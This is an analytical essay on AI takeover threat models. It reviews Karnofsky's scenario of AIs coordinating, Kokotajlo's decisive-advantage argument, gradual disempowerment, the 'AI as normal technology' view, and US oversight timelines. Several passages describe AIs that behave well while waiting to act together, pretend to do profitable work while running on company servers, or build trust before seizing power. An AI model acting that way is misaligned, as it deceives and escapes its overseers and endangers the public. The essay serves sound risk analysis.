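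Karnofsky describes how AIs might keep people from switching off their computers. He expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy because they are profitable, perhaps giving them direct control of robots and weapons. In his scenario, most of the AIs behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. They also need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run without interference. A human ally might rent one for them, or they might use a company's servers while pretending to do profitable work for it.

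Karnofsky compares the last step to a revolution. Rebels avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to join forces, and then a country can go from peace to fighting very quickly. He expects some warning signs, but doubts people would act on them in time.

The argument depends on the AIs sharing a goal and coordinating, which Karnofsky asks readers to assume. He argues that AIs with different owners wouldn't keep each other in check if they preferred to side with one another. That is true, but such a preference is a lot to assume of systems that rival companies trained separately. It is easier to believe of copies of one model. A conspiracy of 300 million people would fail at once because some of them would object and tell somebody, while copies of a single model might all keep the secret or all refuse to take part.

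The number of copies also matters less than where they work. A hundred million copies writing advertisements have less power than a thousand that manage an army's supplies. Karnofsky's case is therefore strongest if people have already given AIs important jobs, and much weaker if nearly all the copies have jobs in which they can't move money or machines.

### Whether a slow takeoff can produce one winner

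If AI capability grows over years, rival projects have time to keep up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might still get far enough ahead to take over the world. He accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, warships changed so quickly after 1850 that the best fleet of one decade was obsolete in the next. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

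Kokotajlo argued that a company could keep its lead by hoarding ideas. It can use everything its rivals publish as well as its own secrets, so it doesn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. He also doubted that spying would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but didn't test a bomb until four years after the United States. He put the chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

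Readers criticized the historical argument. One argued that if the Germany of 1939 had gone back to 1910, its tanks would soon have run out of fuel, because the world of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough. The same reader pointed out that American forces entered Afghanistan in 2001 with far better weapons than their opponents and still suffered a political defeat. Others thought a company that refused to sell its technology would earn less than its rivals and fall behind.

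Kokotajlo later found what he considered a worse mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose everyone in a field finds 50 ideas a year, and the leader is 150 ideas ahead. The others need three years to catch up. If progress becomes ten times as fast, they find 500 ideas a year and catch up in less than four months. The leader would now need to be 1,500 ideas ahead to have a three-year lead. At the old speed, that would have been a 30-year lead, so the acceleration hasn't made a three-year lead any easier to gain.

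The leader could still extend its lead if most new ideas came from its own laboratory. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for the 30% figure. Christiano accepted that a major country might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

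Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, not by going to war with it. The company's own AIs would probably have gained control of the company first. His correction doesn't undermine this scenario, because the company would need the trust of officials, not a lead of anything like 30 years. The scenario became the plot of *AI 2027*.

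### What happens when institutions need people less

People could also lose control without any AI plotting against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People have some direct control over them through voting and choosing what to buy. Companies and governments also depend on people to work, pay taxes and obey orders, so they have to keep enough people reasonably content.

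AI could remove this dependence one job at a time. A company that replaces its staff with AI no longer has to worry about strikes. A government that uses AI for its office work no longer needs thousands of officials who might refuse an illegal order. An army of machines wouldn't hesitate as the soldiers in Leipzig did. Each replacement can make sense to the manager who orders it, especially if a competitor has already done the same.

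In 2024 about 84% of the US federal government's revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of which people pay out of their wages. If AI did nearly all the work, the government would have to raise most of its money from the companies that owned the AI. It would have a strong reason to please those companies and less reason to listen to everyone else.

Oil states give some idea of the result. Saudi Arabia doesn't tax its citizens' salaries and doesn't hold national elections. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently last at least half a century after a government stops needing its citizens' money. However, Norway still needed its citizens to work and serve in the army, so it is only a partial test.

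Kulveit and colleagues expect the changes to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can pay for campaigns against rules that would slow it down. AI-made news and entertainment can make people more comfortable with the change. As people do less of the work, they understand less of what their institutions are doing, which makes it harder for them to object.

This process could take decades, and it might never include a seizure of power. But it could make a takeover faster by removing safeguards before an AI tries to seize power. Today a general strike would bring any country to a halt within days. If people did only 5% of the work, whoever ruled could probably wait out the strike.

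The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this leave out resistance. He says the feedback in them only makes matters worse, as if people would watch their own decline without fighting it. He expects serious conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI exists, because people will react to what they think is coming.

Public resistance can help end the use of a technology that still works, as when Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 after decades of protest. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the public also resists, and dislikes OpenBrain by 60% to 25%, but the protests fail because the government fears China more than its own voters. Resistance has the best chance while the economy and the army still depend on the people who object.

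### Why adoption might take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will have plenty of time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. Invention can be very fast, but they think AI's benefits and harms come mainly from using it, and organisations change slowly.

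The main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electric motors had done little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from the motors only after they had rearranged their buildings around production lines, retrained their workers and changed how they managed them.

Mistakes slow adoption further when lives are at stake. One company's tool for warning hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in the tests but didn't help spot new cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies couldn't let them learn by crashing.

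Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give a dangerous AI much authority. Organisations try a new system on unimportant tasks first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

This is a good test for an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but a poor one for an AI that understands them and behaves well until it has enough power. Agent-5 gets its access this way, by building up a record of excellent work. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AIs to catch it lying. They may be right, but their argument then depends on how well those methods work, and slow adoption helps only by giving developers more time to improve them.

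The essay leaves out military AI because the subject involves classified capabilities and would need a separate study. That is a large gap for anyone using the essay to rule out a takeover, because armies have some of the strongest reasons to adopt AI quickly, and they control the resources that matter most in the final seizure.

Another critique, oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, it may not keep behaving like earlier technologies. An AI that could redesign a workplace and train the staff would remove some of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity.

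### Adoption since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor's adoption figures come from an August 2024 survey, which found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it took up no more than 3.5% of working hours. The same economists repeated the survey in August 2025 and found that about 55% of adults used it, for nearly 6% of working hours. More than a billion people worldwide now use AI. Its use is growing quickly, but most work still doesn't involve it.

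The figures from 2026 vary greatly between kinds of work. Few of the new humanoid robots went to factories, and code review held back the software firms that Chen and Stratton studied. Both results fit slow diffusion.

AI companies, which build AI, understand it and badly want to use it, evidently don't need decades to adopt it. At Anthropic, the share of research that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from almost nothing to about a quarter within months. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

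The national average for AI adoption is therefore the wrong measure of how soon a takeover could become possible. Agent-5 needs only one AI company, a few hundred senior officials and the army's suppliers, not every school and dental surgery. Slow adoption elsewhere would still help people resist, because those who did their own work could go on strike or run the power stations by hand.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting contest that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished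 in a statistical tie. A year earlier the professionals had been well ahead. The prediction hasn't failed yet, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

### Whether protections are strengthening fast enough

In slides for a talk on the same ideas, Narayanan said the world has "work to do" to prepare for catastrophic risks but is "on track". Whether that is right depends on whether the protections arrive before the AI they are meant to control.

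The American government started with voluntary measures. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CGTN (2026) reports that an executive order soon afterwards told three government bodies to set up a clearinghouse where companies could volunteer to help find and fix software flaws. The order also led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. In September campaigners complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government was keeping this framework confidential, so outsiders couldn't judge it.

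Tests before release can miss the most dangerous period. In *AI 2027*, Britain's AI testers have an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company takes this to mean deployment to customers. It uses its best models only internally, so the testers never see them. A real agreement that covers only public releases could also leave internal models untested.

Evaluators who work inside the companies could close this gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, describes giving six people from METR nearly the same access as employees. The company can't veto their reports, though it can remove some narrow details. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These evaluators might well have seen the warning signs about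 Agent-4. But publishing a warning may not stop a project, and in the story even a front-page newspaper warning isn't enough.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have until the end of December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they know exactly what to check.

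Congress is further behind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that were still pending in early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

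The table puts these dates next to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts.

| Date | What is due or expected |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies have safety teams and outside auditors |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls |
| During 2027 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down |
| By the end of 2027 | A 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks |
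| July 2028 | Most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect, if it becomes law at the start of 2027 |

If these forecasts are right, only the voluntary measures will be ready in time, and a company could abandon them under pressure from a rival. If the forecasts are three years too early, Congress could pass a law, find its flaws and pass a better one. Governments could also buy time by slowing AI down. Kokotajlo, in a discussion with Lawfare, described *AI 2040*, a plan he and his co-authors have since proposed, in which America and China are so open about their research that neither has to race the other.

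Most of these measures apply to the companies that build AI. In *AI 2027*, however, their customers make many of the decisions that make the takeover permanent. Politicians stop checking the AI's advice, generals remove people from military decisions, and officials waive permits for new factories. An audit of OpenBrain wouldn't prevent any of these decisions. A defence ministry could decide today to keep people in control of ammunition, repairs and the order to fire, without waiting for Congress or knowing when superintelligence will arrive.
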